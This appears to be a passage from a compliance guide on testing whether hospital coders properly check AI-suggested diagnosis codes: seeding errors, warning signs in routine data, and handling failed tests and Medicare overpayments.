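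A hospital with a lot of bad coding can therefore still have a small net error. If its overcharges equal 7% of its payments and its undercharges equal 4%, the net error is 3%, below the 5% that would trigger a larger sample under the HHS OIG rule. But the billing errors total 11% of payments. Hospitals should report overcharges and undercharges as well as the net error.

Seeding wrong codes can also show whether reviewers are more lenient with codes that bring in money. A fairer test adds the same wrong code to two kinds of chart, because comparing different codes would be misleading when some are harder to judge than others. For example, an unsupported E87.1 (hyponatremia) adds $1,291 to a pneumonia stay that has no other complication or comorbidity (CC), but nothing to one that already has a CC.

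Suppose coders catch 100 of 200 seeded E87.1 codes (50%) when the code raises the payment and 130 of 200 (65%) when it doesn't. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Chart length is unlikely to explain it either. The patients whose payment doesn't change already have another complication, so their charts are probably longer, which should make the errors harder to catch.

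If the screen displays a code's effect on the DRG, the hospital can hide it and repeat the test. If the gap in catch rates disappears, the display was probably influencing the coders. If the gap remains, the hospital should look at targets and bonuses, since experienced coders know which codes pay more. A higher catch rate for codes that raise the payment would be good, because it would mean coders check those codes more carefully.

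### Warning signs in routine data

Tests take time, so a hospital also needs cheap signals that tell it where to test next. Each of these has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times are too short to read the record | The coder read the record before opening the suggestions | Measure the time from opening the record to finishing the chart |
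| Reviewers make identical choices | The cases are simple, or clear rules leave little to judge | Give the same coders similar charts without suggestions |
| A diagnosis becomes more common but its treatment doesn't | Coders now find milder cases that they used to miss | Review charts from before and after the rise |

*Automated clinical coding* gives a rough baseline for how long coding takes. A coder in Scotland's National Health Service handles about 60 cases a day, or 7 to 8 minutes per case. American inpatient records may take much longer, so a hospital should use its own times from before it introduced the software. In either country, a median approval time of 40 seconds for a whole chart would suggest that coders are not checking the codes against the record.

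Coders normally differ in how often they agree with the software. 3M Health Information Systems' *Man vs. the Machine* reports that, for heart failure stays with an MCC at one organization, the share of billed codes that matched the software's suggestions ranged from 60% to 90%, depending on the coder. A hospital where every coder matched the software 98% of the time would be unusual enough to investigate. 3M treats the variation as a sign that coders are inconsistent and that the customer isn't getting the software's full value. Common rules make coding more consistent, but if managers press coders to agree with the software, they can no longer use unusually high agreement as a warning sign.

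A diagnosis can also become more common because the coding guidelines changed. A hospital can check whether the rise began when the change took effect or when the software went live.

### After a failed test

A hospital should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. It can start by setting the share of approved codes that it will allow to be wrong. In the example with 10,000 suggestions, a 2% limit would mean approving no more than 184 of the 800 wrong codes. Reviewers would have to catch at least 77% of the wrong codes, so a catch rate of 60% would fail.

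The hospital can usually switch off only the suggestions that failed, such as those for E87.1 based on a laboratory value alone. Coders can still add the code themselves when the record supports it. If several unrelated codes fail, the problem probably lies in the approval step, and the hospital should return to coding without suggestions until it has fixed that step.

To review past claims, the hospital can use the log, which should show every claim on which a reviewer approved the suggestion. The review should go back to the start of the problem, which may be the installation, a software update or a change to the prompt. Someone can read all the claims if there are 80, but with 8,000 the hospital needs a random sample large enough to estimate the total overpayment. The HHS OIG precision rule is a reasonable guide to the sample size.

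The hospital should return any Medicare overpayments within the 60-day limit and correct the claims. It should also correct the problem list and record the rejected code, so that the software doesn't propose it again.

HHS OIG issued new guidance for Medicare Advantage in February 2026. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *From 1999 to Prime Time*, the abusive practices it lists include failing to delete unsupported diagnoses found in chart reviews and using prompts, including AI-generated ones, to add diagnoses that the patient didn't have or that didn't affect care. The guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *OIG Issues New Industry Compliance Program Guidance for Medicare Advantage* (2026) notes, but an insurer that disregarded it would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know these practices were considered abusive.

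Nym advises identifying the cause of a problem before changing a rule, then verifying that the correction worked. The retest needs new seeded errors, because coders will remember the old ones, and enough of them to tell a real improvement from chance. If coders caught 60 of 100 errors before the correction and 70 of 100 after it, the difference could easily be chance, but a rise from 60 to 80 almost certainly isn't. The hospital can then switch the suggestion back on in one department and measure the catch rate there before restoring it everywhere.
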